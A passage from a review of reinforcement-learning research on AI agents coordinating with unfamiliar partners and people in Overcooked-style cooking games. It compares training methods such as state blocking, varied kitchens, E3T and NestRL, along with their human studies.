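| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already worked well with one another. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the saved states more than doubled the cross-play score, and no pair failed completely any more. These agents had no memory, so they could not have improved by learning a partner's habits during a game.

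The gap between the two scores shrank from 61 points to 8 in Forced Coordination, from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit, and from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues describe it as nearly closed, but that is true only of Forced Coordination. Some of the remaining gap in Coordination Ring may come from differences in skill. A few agents found a faster way to work and scored around 300 with copies of themselves, and a slower partner would slow them down. Clashing conventions could also account for some of the gap, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

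The ten training runs were also not fully independent, because all the agents used the same saved states, which their test partners had helped to create. Starting from shared positions might have led the agents to develop the same habits, which would raise their cross-play scores without making them more robust. Testing them with agents from outside the group would show how much this mattered.

Knott and colleagues had already tried starting training games from positions in human play, with mixed results. CoMeDi's mixed-play also has agents continue from positions that two conventions produced, and Sarkar and colleagues describe it as widening the range of states that agents encounter. Some of its benefit in games with people may therefore come from practice in more situations.

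### Could more random training explain it?

The gap also shrinks if agents act more randomly during training. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) raised the entropy coefficient, a setting that rewards agents for unpredictable choices, as high as 0.50. The earlier Overcooked studies they cite used at most 0.1. After training, each agent always took its most probable action. As the coefficient rose, cross-play scores in the original kitchens approached self-play scores, although the agents had trained only with copies of themselves from ordinary starting positions.

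Forkel and colleagues explain this through conventions rather than coverage. In one of their examples, two players choose A, B or C. They gain 2 if both choose A or both choose B, lose 2 if one chooses A and the other B, and gain 1 if either chooses C. Ordinary self-play settles on A in some runs and B in others, so agents from separate runs average 0 together. But when a partner is still choosing almost at random, A and B score lower on average than C because their gains and losses cancel out. With enough randomness in training, every run learns to prefer C, and agents from separate runs score 1 every time. The researchers prove that a high enough coefficient always leads to a single policy, under idealised conditions in which the agent learns separate probabilities for every possible history of play.

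On this account, the original kitchens do contain competing conventions, and randomness stops agents from committing to one. But more random agents also encounter more situations, so the Overcooked results fit both explanations. The case for conventions is stronger in Hanabi, where private codes are a known problem. Raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score in two-player Hanabi from 15.45 to 24.45. But in a third game, Yokai, the gap closed only when the agents were too random to learn effectively.

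### Kitchens with a hidden recipe

Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original kitchens are a poor test of zero-shot coordination, and built OvercookedV2 to make communication necessary. In their experiments, players start in random places and see only two squares in each direction. The team must cook one of two recipes, and the choice may change after a delivery. Only one player can see the display showing the current recipe. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so a cook who ignores the partner and alternates between the recipes averages zero.

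The new layouts come in three kinds, each with a simple and a larger version:

- **Grounded Coordination.** The player who knows the recipe can press a button that reveals it to the other, but pressing it costs points.
- **Test-Time Protocol Formation.** There is no such button. The players receive a signal after a correct delivery, which they can use to work out a code as they play.
- **Demo Cook.** There is neither a button nor a delivery signal. The uninformed player has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the partner carries or puts in the pot.

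The second kind calls for adaptation in the strict sense. Suppose half of all partners leave an onion on the counter to ask for recipe 1, and the other half use the same signal to ask for recipe 2. A game has time for eight deliveries, each of which gains 20 points if correct and loses 20 if wrong. An agent that always reads the onion the same way scores 160 with half the partners and −160 with the rest, for an average of zero. An agent that guesses once, notices whether the delivery was correct and then follows the partner's code averages 140, because its first delivery averages zero and the other seven earn 20 points each. Wider state coverage cannot help the agent with the fixed reading, because the same onion in the same place means different recipes with different partners.

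The table shows average cross-play scores for four training methods. For comparison, ordinary self-play agents scored between 145 and 194 when paired with copies of themselves in five of these layouts.

| Layout | Self-play | Self-play with saved states | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
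| Test-Time Protocol Formation, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

All four methods did poorly. Self-play agents had learned private signals, such as leaving an ingredient on the middle counter, and with a stranger they either stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup. These agents had memory, so they could in principle have tracked which signals led to correct deliveries. Other-Play, which swapped the two ingredients at random during training, reduced the losses in most layouts but did not teach the agents to form a code.

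Fictitious Co-Play had the highest cross-play score in both code-forming layouts, but its scores of 6 and 23 points amount to at most about one correct soup per game. Its agents scored only 35 and 95 in those layouts when paired with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues suggest that a copy may be an unfamiliar partner for an agent that trained only with a population. They also say that their population was small and that a larger one might help. It had 24 partners, three checkpoints from each of eight self-play runs, while the original method had 96. But more partners would not guarantee success, as Ni and colleagues showed with their signalling game.

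Gessler and colleagues did not test Off-Belief Learning, but they expect it to do well where a button reveals the recipe and to struggle where players must invent a code.

### Do the new kitchens test adaptation?

State coverage still matters in some of the new layouts. In the simple version of Demo Cook, the saved states raised cross-play from 36 to 112. On the same layout, *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports 117 with Other-Play, compared with the original 47, and attributes the gain to centring the view on the agent instead of giving it a map of the whole kitchen. Agents given the full map had formed extra conventions tied to particular squares, another cause of failure.

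Benintendi and colleagues' own method, MATE, reached 132. It gives each agent a map of where its partner was just attending, limited to the area the agent can see, and trains both agents to attend to the same objects. If the informed partner walks up carrying an ingredient, the map can draw the other agent's attention to it. The researchers did not try the code-forming layouts or test with people. A person would need a device such as an eye tracker to supply an attention map.

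Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, measured whether one trained agent's observations and history helped predict its partner's actions, beyond what the partner already knew. This information helped in nine of 11 OvercookedV2 layouts but only one of the five original kitchens, so the redesign made private information matter. Yet agents with memory did not score significantly higher than agents without it in any of the 11 layouts.

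This result comes from agents playing with the partners they trained with. These partners already share a code, and a signal such as an onion on the counter may be visible when the agent needs it. An agent needs memory when a stranger uses the same signal to mean something else. Training only by self-play therefore does little to develop the memory that the code-forming layouts require, even though the agent's network has the capacity for it.

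### What this implies for varied partners

These experiments weaken one argument for training with varied partners. An agent that starts to score well with strangers in the original kitchens has not necessarily learned to adapt to them, because practice in more situations can produce much of the same improvement. Fictitious Co-Play's large gain from including past checkpoints as partners, for example, might come from learning to adapt or from practice in more situations. Gessler and colleagues did not run Fictitious Co-Play in the original kitchens, so they cannot say how much its partners add beyond that practice.

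Varied partners can still be useful, because a population is a practical way to find the situations that strangers are likely to create. The saved states came from games between different agents. Some agents also do more than react to the current situation. Zhang and colleagues' agent tended to choose a different pot in the same position depending on how well trained its partner was, and wider coverage of situations alone would not produce that.

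The tests also involved no people. Cross-play paired agents trained by the same method, which tend to be similar in skill. Gessler and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar teammates in general vary more in skill and strategy, and that the original Overcooked can be a harder test when played with such teammates. A person may also change habits during a game or want something other than points. OvercookedV2 has an interface for human players, but its developers left tests with people to future work.

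### State-Blocked Coordination

A more recent method deliberately varies the situations and has been tested with people. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) discourage a training partner from entering certain states so that it has to find another way to do the task. Their method, State-Blocked Coordination, needs no ready-made population of partners and no changes to the kitchen. But it trains a second policy to play the partner, so it varies partners and situations together.

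The second policy learns by self-play and receives a description of the blocked states. Its reward at each step is

r − α Σ 1 / (‖s′ − s̃‖ + ε),

where r is the ordinary reward, s′ is the state the players have just reached, and the sum covers each blocked state s̃. The penalty grows as the players come closer to a blocked state. The setting α controls its strength, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. With one state blocked, the partner might go round the counter the other way. With a different state blocked, the same policy behaves differently, so it can stand in for many partners.

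The main agent plays about half its games with copies of itself and half with the second policy, which trains at the same time. The main agent earns the ordinary reward and does not know which states are blocked. Some states are essential, such as those in which a player picks up a plate, and a partner that avoids them is of little use. The algorithm therefore chooses a state to block with probability proportional to exp(−βΔV), where ΔV is the expected loss from blocking it. During training, β rises from 0 to 1, so by the end a state with an expected loss of 2 points is chosen about a seventh as often as one with no expected loss.

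In cross-play, the agent scored 168 in Counter Circuit and 316 in Coordination Ring, compared with 107 and 166 for Fictitious Co-Play. Its score in Counter Circuit fell to 38 without the partners that avoid blocked states, and to 69 without copies of itself as partners. Kang and colleagues also used a game in which four agents must spread out to four different goals. They can divide the goals in 24 ways, so the agents had to cope with real differences in who went where. Kang and colleagues' agents averaged 957 points in cross-play and 982 with copies of themselves, while Fictitious Co-Play scored 236 in cross-play.

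The researchers then recruited 40 people, who each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven types of agent in each of the five original kitchens. Participants did not know which type they were playing with. State-Blocked Coordination had the highest average score in every kitchen. Its teams delivered 2.9 soups per game, compared with 1.2 for self-play, 1.4 for Fictitious Co-Play and 2.6 for E3T, a method that mixes random actions into self-play. Participants also gave it the highest ratings for working well as a team.

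Kang and colleagues conclude that the agent adapts flexibly to people. In one example, a self-play agent bumped into a person and carried on alone, while their agent took an ingredient the person had passed over the counter and delivered the soup. Its teams also had the fewest collisions per delivery, but this measure favours any agent that delivers more soup. Taking an ingredient from the counter may only require recognising a useful situation. The study did not compare early and late play or check whether the agent acted differently with different people in the same situation.

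The comparison also favoured the new method somewhat. Kang and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen. Fictitious Co-Play again had a small population (30 partners), and the agent that was meant to learn from many kitchens trained in only five.

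## Varying the kitchen as well as the partner

State-Blocked Coordination creates new situations within a single kitchen. Training in many kitchens can also expose an agent to new situations. The agent may need this practice anyway, because a household robot has to work in homes it has never seen.

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested the effects of varied levels and varied partners separately in four games. In all four, agents that trained in more levels did better in new ones, and with about 1,000 training levels the gap between their performance in familiar and new levels almost disappeared. Larger partner populations raised scores in Overcooked and the team game Capture the Flag, but made no significant difference in the other two games, in which players gather apples or cross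 a crowded grid. Most of the gain in Overcooked came from increasing the population from one agent to two.

### Training in a different kitchen every game

Jha and colleagues asked whether varied kitchens could replace varied partners. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, trains an agent only with copies of itself but changes the kitchen from game to game. Write S(π, p; k) for the expected score of policy π with partner p in kitchen k. A population method averages this score over many partners in one kitchen. Cross-Environment Cooperation averages it over kitchens and maximises

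J(π) = E[S(π, π; k)], with k drawn at random.

Jha and colleagues first tried this in a small game called Dual Destination. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid without walls, with two green squares equally far from each player. The players lose 1 point per step and earn 3 points for each step in which they stand on different green squares. With perfect play, they reach the squares in three steps and then gain a net 2 points in each of the remaining 97, for a total of 191 points out of a conceivable 200, or 0.955.

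Agents trained by self-play settle on a convention such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner from another training run that learned the reverse. An agent trained with a varied population can respond to whichever way its partner goes, but it has practised with only one arrangement of the squares and starting positions. The Fictitious Co-Play agent, which was trained this way, failed when tested on 100 new arrangements.

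The Cross-Environment Cooperation agent trained with random positions that never included the original ones. With new partners, it scored 0.931 in the original arrangement and 0.966 in the new ones. A likely reason is that in most random arrangements, each player has a green square that is easier to reach. An agent that has learned to look at the positions can then tell who should go where, so it has little need for a private rule.

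The advantage shrinks when the positions leave the players more to agree on. A harder version adds two pink squares to the grid, and the players can score on either the green pair or the pink pair. The table shows scores with new partners.

| Training | Original positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself, varied positions | 0.404 | 0.446 |
| Partner population, original positions | 0.251 | 0.005 |
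| Copies of itself, original positions | 0.083 | 0.004 |

The agent trained in varied positions still did best, but it scored less than half of what it had scored in the simpler game.

### A generator for kitchens

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. It keeps only the walls of one of the five original layouts, places an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving counter where the players can reach them, and adds a second set on the remaining walls. It also chooses new starting positions and sometimes rotates the kitchen 90 degrees. If the objects end up where they are in one of the original layouts, the program starts again, so the agent never trains in those five kitchens. But it does train within their walls, so they are more familiar to it than a completely new design would be.

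Each agent trained for 3 billion steps. In cross-play in the five original kitchens, Cross-Environment Cooperation had a higher average score than self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, although the agents from the other three methods had trained in those kitchens. In 100 other kitchens from the generator, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero.

The agents that scored zero had each trained in a single kitchen, where the pot and the onions never moved, so they could earn full marks by learning fixed routes. Varied partners gave them no reason to learn how to find a pot somewhere else, so the zeros do not show that varied partners are useless.

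Jha and colleagues also gave some of their agents another 100 million steps of self-play in one of the original kitchens. This fine-tuning raised cross-play scores in that kitchen but lowered them in the 100 new ones. McKee and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in Overcooked, where agents trained in 100 or 1,000 levels did better in a familiar level than agents trained in 10,000.

A later comparison by Kang and colleagues was less favourable to Cross-Environment Cooperation. In cross-play, it scored 52 in Counter Circuit and 81 in Forced Coordination, while Fictitious Co-Play scored 107 and 140. The two were close in Coordination Ring, where Cross-Environment Cooperation scored 175 and Fictitious Co-Play 166. Short training does not explain the lower scores, because Cross-Environment Cooperation was trained for 3 billion steps and Fictitious Co-Play for 30 million.

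### E3T: a partner that acts partly at random

E3T gets variety from a single partner. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, define the partner's policy as

π_partner = (1 − ε) π_copy + ε π_random,

where π_copy is a copy of the agent and π_random chooses among all actions with equal probability. In most kitchens they set ε to 0.5. If the copy has a clear favourite among the six actions, the partner takes it about 58 per cent of the time, because a random choice sometimes lands on the same action. The partner still knows how to cook, but it wanders off, pauses and puts things in odd places.

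The agent also has a second network that predicts the partner's next action from the current situation and the partner's last five situations and actions. The agent receives this prediction before choosing its own action. The partner receives a random prediction instead, which keeps the two from developing shared habits and imitates a person who pays no attention to the agent.

E3T needs no population, so it trains quickly. The table shows the time needed to train one agent in Cramped Room and the average score with human proxies in the five original kitchens.

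| Method | Training time (hours) | Score with human proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.5 | 65.8 |
| Population-based training | 2.7 | 66.8 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 7.6 | 71.7 |
| Maximum entropy | 17.9 | 89.7 |
| E3T | 1.9 | 114.1 |

Yan and colleagues tested the two parts separately with simulated partners. Prediction alone improved on self-play in every kitchen. Random actions alone helped in four of the five kitchens. The exception was Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup without the other, and they set ε to zero there. In a three-player football game, self-play agents from separate runs scored in 7 per cent of attempts, compared with 49 per cent when training included random actions.

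With 20 people, E3T also outscored the maximum-entropy agent. Yan and colleagues took the other methods' scores with people from earlier studies.

### Eighty people in two kitchens

Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific. Half played in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. Each game lasted 200 steps, and participants played with a different type of agent each time. After each game, they answered seven questions about their partner.

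Cross-Environment Cooperation scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play (p < 0.001), although it had never trained in either of the test kitchens. It scored lower than E3T, which had trained in them. Cross-Environment Cooperation still scored lower than E3T after fine-tuning, so unfamiliarity with the kitchens does not fully explain the difference.

The ratings went the other way. People found Cross-Environment Cooperation the most adaptive of the agents, the most consistent, the least frustrating and the most enjoyable to work with. They rated its fine-tuned version significantly higher overall than both E3T and Fictitious Co-Play (p < 0.01). They rated E3T as less adaptive even though it was built to predict its partner's next action, a prediction that an agent can use either to make room for its partner or to reach the pot first.

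Some participants also played with self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained in a different kitchen, and they found these agents the most frustrating.

Cross-Environment Cooperation had the fewest collisions with people on average. Jha and colleagues suggest that it learned to keep out of the way as a general norm, since this helps in almost any kitchen. Their measure is a plain count of collisions, which favours an agent that moves less or does less of the work. Kang and colleagues counted collisions per delivery, which has the opposite bias.

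### When following a person costs points

Jha and colleagues suggest that scores and ratings differ because an agent that adapts to a person's weak strategy will score less than one that sticks to a better strategy. While playing with the agents, they also noticed that those trained with Cross-Environment Cooperation were much better at getting out of a player's way, even where this might lower the score.

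A change to the left-right game shows how this can happen. Suppose that matching on the left earns 1 point a round, matching on the right earns 0.6, and the person starts by going right. An agent that also goes right earns 6 points in ten rounds. An agent that always goes left earns nothing until the person switches. If the person switches after three rounds, that agent earns 7 points in the remaining seven. It gets the higher score by making the person do all the adapting.

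The study did not test this explanation. Doing so would require measuring how good each person's strategy was and how many points the agent lost by going along with it. Cross-Environment Cooperation may also have scored lower because its agents were less skilled at the cooking task. Its scores were still rising when training ended, and Jha and colleagues lacked the resources to continue.

It is also unclear whether the agent was deferring to people. It trained with copies of itself, and only to score points. Two copies that block each other in a corridor both lose time, so stepping aside improves their score. The agent may keep this habit with a person even in situations where it no longer helps the score. To the person, this feels like deference and might be just as welcome, but nothing in the training would preserve the habit if a pushier one scored better. The fine-tuned agents would be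 useful to check for such a change, because they had more practice at scoring in one particular kitchen.

Jha and colleagues conclude from cross-play with other algorithms that their agent learned to adapt rather than follow a single strategy. They also compared where agents went in Counter Circuit. Self-play agents kept to one route around the counter, clockwise in one run and anticlockwise in another, and seemed to use at most one pot. The Cross-Environment Cooperation agent covered the kitchen more evenly and spent the most time near both pots, both onion piles, the plates and the serving counter. An agent that knows every useful place in the kitchen can see which jobs its partner has left undone and do them, without learning anything about the partner. These results therefore fit wider state coverage as well as they fit adaptation.

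### Cross-Environment Co-Play

Zhang and colleagues later combined both kinds of variety in a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play. It has two stages:

1. Train six agents separately by self-play, each across the kitchens that Jha and colleagues' program generates. Save each one early, midway and late in training, which gives 18 partners.
2. Freeze the partners and train a new agent with them, drawing both the partner and the kitchen at random.

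The new agent maximises

J(π) = E[S(π, p; k)] − λL,

where L is its error in predicting the next state of the game and λ sets how much the error counts. The prediction uses the agent's memory of the game so far and the action it is about to take. Since the next state depends partly on what the partner does, the agent has to store information about the partner to predict it well. E3T predicts the partner's action directly and shows the agent the result, whereas here the prediction only influences what the agent remembers.

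Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in a foraging game with two goals on a grid, where the players score only if both reach the same goal and stay there. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents failed when the goals were in new places. Cross-Environment Cooperation agents did well with new goal positions when their partner was familiar, but their score dropped with a new partner. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, they scored about half as much as Cross-Environment Co-Play agents.

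Varied positions cannot remove every convention. For example, an agent might learn to choose the goal nearest the top of the grid. This rule works wherever the goals are, provided the partner follows it too, but a partner from another training run may prefer the goal nearest the left edge. Training in more positions only gives each agent more practice with its own rule. A partner population can include agents that follow each rule, which gives the agent in training a reason to watch which way its partner is going.

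In Overcooked, Cross-Environment Co-Play had the highest average cross-play score in the five original kitchens and outscored Cross-Environment Cooperation in 100 new ones. Co-Play's cross-play scores fell clearly when Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task.

They then recruited 73 people and assigned each to either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Each person played one 200-step game with each of six agents: Cross-Environment Co-Play, Cross-Environment Cooperation, Fictitious Co-Play, the maximum-entropy agent, CoMeDi and PACE, a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner. Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher than the other five across the two kitchens. People also rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. It had never trained in these kitchens, though four of the other agents had.

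E3T was not among the six, although it had outscored Cross-Environment Cooperation when playing with people in the same two kitchens. The study therefore does not show whether varying both partners and kitchens beats the best method trained in one kitchen. The same agent came first in both score and rating, which suggests that a high score and a high rating can go together.

### What the agent remembers about its partner

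Zhang and colleagues examined what the agent had learned about its partners. They worked out which move the agent expected a partner to make by comparing the partner's current position with its position in the agent's prediction of the next state. These predictions were right more often than chance for both simulated partners and people, and were more accurate for people who scored better. The agent may therefore be worst at anticipating the weaker players who most need a partner that can adjust.

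The agent's memory also held information about its partner's stage of training, unlike the memory of a Cross-Environment Cooperation agent. Varying only the kitchens had evidently given that agent little incentive to track its partner's skill.

An agent might store such information without using it. To check, Zhang and colleagues recorded 8,000 games and looked for situations that an agent had met more than ten times with partners from each stage. They left out the first ten steps of each game, when the agent would have had little chance to judge its partner. For each situation s, they computed

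I(s) = ⅓ Σ_z KL(π(a | s, z) ‖ π̄(a | s)).

Here z is the partner's stage, π(a | s, z) is how often the agent took action a with partners from that stage, and π̄ is the average over the three stages. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. I(s) ranges from zero, when the agent acts the same way with every partner, to log 3, when it always takes a different action for each stage.

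For every agent in all five kitchens, the average was significantly higher than shuffled labels would produce (p < 0.001). In Cramped Room, for instance, one agent tended to move away from a poorly trained partner more than from a better one. The situation on the screen was the same in both cases, so the agent must have been using its memory of the game.

This is some of the best evidence that an agent trained with varied partners changes its play to suit them, but it has gaps. Earlier play with a weak partner might leave the agent in the middle of a different plan, which would affect its next action even if it had inferred nothing about the partner. The test also does not measure how many points the changes gained, and it concerns only skill. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's memory captures a broad level of skill rather than what a particular partner intends to do.

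### Are varied partners still needed?

Jha and colleagues conclude that varying the environment can improve cooperation with strangers more than varying the partner does. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, find that an agent needs both kinds of variation, though the two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions.

Whether varied environments are enough largely depends on how many good solutions a task has. In the basic Dual Destination game, the positions usually determine who should go where, and training with varied positions was enough. In the version with green and pink squares and in the foraging game, two players can do equally well in several ways, and the agents trained only with copies of themselves lost about half their score or more. Overcooked lies in between. A sensible cook can often work out the next job from the state of the kitchen,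 but Zhang and colleagues found that self-play agents trained in many kitchens still formed different habits. In Counter Circuit, some agents holding an onion below a pot would use that pot, while others would walk on to the left.

Jha and colleagues tried combining the two kinds of variety by adding E3T's half-random partner to their generated kitchens. The average score in the five original kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suggest that random partners and changing kitchens together made the task too hard for the size of network and the length of training. The choice of a half-random partner may also have contributed, since about a fifth of the generated kitchens have the walls of Forced Coordination, the layout where Yan and colleagues had turned the random actions off. The result may not apply to partners that know how to cook but follow different habits.

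Moderate variety among partners was enough for Cross-Environment Co-Play to succeed when the agent also had many kitchens to practise in and a reason to predict its partner. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in each population differed in the actions they chose in the same situation. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the Cross-Environment Co-Play population scored 0.30, about the same as Fictitious Co-Play's 0.31 and well below CoMeDi's 0.43.

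It is harder to say how much the partners contributed. Cross-Environment Co-Play has both a population and a prediction task, unlike Cross-Environment Cooperation, and no agent in the comparison had the prediction task without the population. It also used far more training, with 18 billion steps for the six partners and 3 billion for the agent, compared with 3 billion for a single self-play agent. Jha and colleagues' agents were still improving after 3 billion steps, so some of the difference could come from the extra training.

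Other work supports varying both, though the evidence for varying kitchens alone is mixed. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for cooperation with new partners in unknown kitchens. Jha and colleagues point out that agents trained for it did poorly with new partners, and that its training kitchens could include some where soup was impossible to make. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes a method that creates partners during training and picks the ones the agent can currently learn most from. When this was combined with a similar way of choosing kitchens, the resulting agents outperformed agents trained with and without populations of partners on the same benchmark. In a study with people, agents trained with this method scored higher than the alternatives, and participants found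 them more adaptive and less frustrating.

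## Partners who adapt in return

Most of the training partners in these experiments were frozen, and few had learned to change their plans to suit another cook, which people do all the time. Someone who keeps bumping into an agent will soon try another route, and if the agent is also changing course, each has to respond to the other's changes. Researchers call this mutual adaptation or co-adaptation. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines it as a process in which teammates change their behaviour, or their understanding of the situation, at the same time.

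### How yielding partners teach an agent to insist

In the left-right game with unequal payoffs, a match on the left earns 1 point and a match on the right earns 0.6. The partner starts on the right, and the agent knows this. The table shows what three policies earn over ten rounds.

| Agent's policy | Partner never switches | Partner gives in after two rounds | Average, even split |
|---|---|---|---|
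| Follow the partner to the right | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Insist on left | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Try left for three rounds, then go right if the partner has not switched | 4.2 | 8 | 6.1 |

If no training partner ever switches, following earns the most, which fits the argument of Strouse and colleagues that frozen partners teach an agent to follow. If every training partner gives in, the agent is rewarded for insisting and will score nothing with a person who stays on the right. With an even mix of the two kinds of partner, the best of the three policies is to test the partner first. An agent that learns this policy goes along only with people who hold out, so someone who prefers the right but politely gives in after two rounds never gets their way.

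The Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model, used in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), puts a number on a person's willingness to switch. Whenever the person and the robot follow different plans, the person adopts the robot's plan at the next step with probability α, called their adaptability. A person with an α of 0 never switches, and one with an α of 1 switches at once. The model also assumes that people base their decisions on only the last few steps. If the partner in the left-right game behaves this way, insisting on left earns an average of

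10 − [1 − (1 − α)¹⁰] / α.

This comes to 8.0 points when α is 0.5 and 3.5 points when it is 0.1. Insisting and following earn the same when α is about 0.23, so an agent that seeks points should insist with anyone more willing to switch than that. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* defends this kind of steering on the grounds that a robot may have information the person lacks. But the robot maximises its own reward, so steering helps the person only if that reward reflects what is good for them.

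### When both players follow

Following can fail too. In the original left-right game, where left and right earn the same reward, copying the partner's last move works well with frozen partners. But if two agents both do this and start on different sides, they never match, because they keep swapping sides for all ten rounds.

They could escape by copying only half the time and otherwise repeating their own last move. They would then have an even chance of matching each round, and once matched they would stay together, averaging about 8 points after starting apart. They would get 9 points if one kept repeating its move and the other copied, but strangers have not agreed on who should lead.

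Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that no learning algorithm can reliably cooperate with every adaptive partner in repeated games of this general kind. This holds even if each partner would cooperate with some fixed strategy, as the copying player does with anyone who stays on one side. An algorithm therefore needs an assumption about how its partner adapts. Loftin and Oliehoek discuss assuming that partners adapt only rationally.

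### NestRL: training in levels

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, assume that one partner's reasoning goes a step further than the other's. They train agents in levels:

1. Write simple level 0 cooks, each of which always makes the same recipe.
2. Train level 1 cooks with the level 0 cooks. A level 1 cook remembers up to five games with the same partner, so it can find out which recipe the partner is making and help with it.
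3. Freeze the level 1 cooks and train the final, level 2 agent with them.

A frozen level 1 cook still adapts, because its fixed policy includes watching its partner and choosing a recipe to match. Training two agents together can also produce adaptive partners, but such pairs form private signals. In tests by Biswas and colleagues, agents trained together succeeded in every game with each other but in under 19 per cent of games with partners from other pairs. They prove that training in levels avoids such signals if the level 0 cooks have none and each new level learns to work perfectly with every partner it trains with. Real training only approximates the second condition.

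The main test uses an Overcooked kitchen with three salads. A counter separates the cooks, and each salad needs one ingredient from each side, so the cooks must settle on the same salad within 40 steps. All three salads earn the same reward.

Level 1 cooks learned to wait, committing to a recipe after their level 0 partner in 85.5 per cent of games. Two cooks that wait for each other have the same problem as two players who copy each other, and the level 2 agent learned to solve it by going first. It committed before its level 1 partner in 79.6 per cent of games, and in 84 per cent of those games the partner's first ingredient suited the level 2 agent's recipe. Agents trained only with level 0 cooks went first in 23 to 46 per cent of games. These figures exclude games in which no ingredient reached the plate, so they omit the worst deadlocks.

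Biswas and colleagues also trained five existing kinds of agent in both ways. The table shows how often each succeeded with level 1 partners it had not encountered before.

| Agent | What it learns about its partner | Trained with level 0 cooks | Trained with level 1 cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Which training partner it is playing with | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | Whatever helps it score, with no separate model of the partner | 53% | 87% |
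| LIAM | What the partner sees and does, within one game | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMx | The same, across several games | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | How the last game unfolded | 44% | 68% |
| NestRL | A summary of their shared games | 63% | 82% |

The choice of training partners evidently mattered more than the design of the agent. Every design improved by at least 19 percentage points, and three of the older designs ended up slightly or clearly ahead of NestRL's own. The results are not strictly comparable across designs, because each design had test partners of its own kind.

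A second kitchen had six recipes, and each partner could make only two of them. The level 2 agent would pick up an ingredient and hold it while watching for a reaction. Level 1 partners responded after a median of 12 steps if they could use the ingredient and 29 if they could not. The agent succeeded in 77 per cent of games, compared with 28 to 41 per cent for the other designs, which had trained only with level 0 cooks. It succeeded mostly by choosing well at the start. Its first ingredient suited the partner in 87 per cent of games, probably because the agent remembered earlier games with the same partner. After a wrong first choice, it switched to a suitable ingredient 61 per cent of the time, and only 21 per cent of those games succeeded.

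GPT-6.1, a language model with no training for the task, was also better at leading a partner than at finding out what a partner could do. It succeeded in 89 per cent of games in the first kitchen, where any partner could follow its choice, but in 33 per cent in the second. Its success rate in the second kitchen rose from 16 per cent in the first game with a partner to 46 per cent in the fifth.

The level 2 agent trains only with partners that are ready to follow, so it might learn to insist and then fail with someone who never switches. But in a foraging game that Biswas and colleagues also tried, it succeeded in 94 per cent of games with scripted partners that pursued only one kind of item, and in 86 per cent with adaptive ones. All the items were worth the same, however, so the agent lost little by changing its target. A harder test would make the agent's own choice more valuable, as in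 the left-right game with unequal payoffs. In ConventionPlay, Sriraman and colleagues train an agent with a mixture of stubborn and adaptive partners, which gives it practice with both.

### NestRL with people

Biswas and colleagues recruited 25 people through Prolific. Each person played two rounds of five games with the NestRL agent and two with PACE. Teams with NestRL delivered a salad in 79.6 per cent of games, compared with 52.0 per cent for teams with PACE (p = 0.024). The NestRL teams' success rate rose over the five games of a round, while the PACE teams' rate stayed roughly level, and the difference in trend was significant (p = 0.008).

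Participants also rated both agents on seven-point scales. They found NestRL more adaptive (4.42 compared with 2.56, p = 0.018) and felt less rushed with it. They rated it higher for proactiveness too (4.24 compared with 2.92), but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). It is surprising that people noticed adaptiveness more clearly than initiative, since the agent had mostly led its simulated partners. A partner who commits early and predictably is easy to follow, so the game goes smoothly, and people may feel that the agent is adapting to them.

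The rising success rate also does not show who adapted to whom, and Biswas and colleagues analysed who committed first only in games with simulated partners. The version of PACE in this study had trained only with level 0 cooks. In simulation, PACE improved from 56 to 83 per cent after training with adaptive partners, so the study does not show that NestRL's design is better for people.

### Agents that adjust during play

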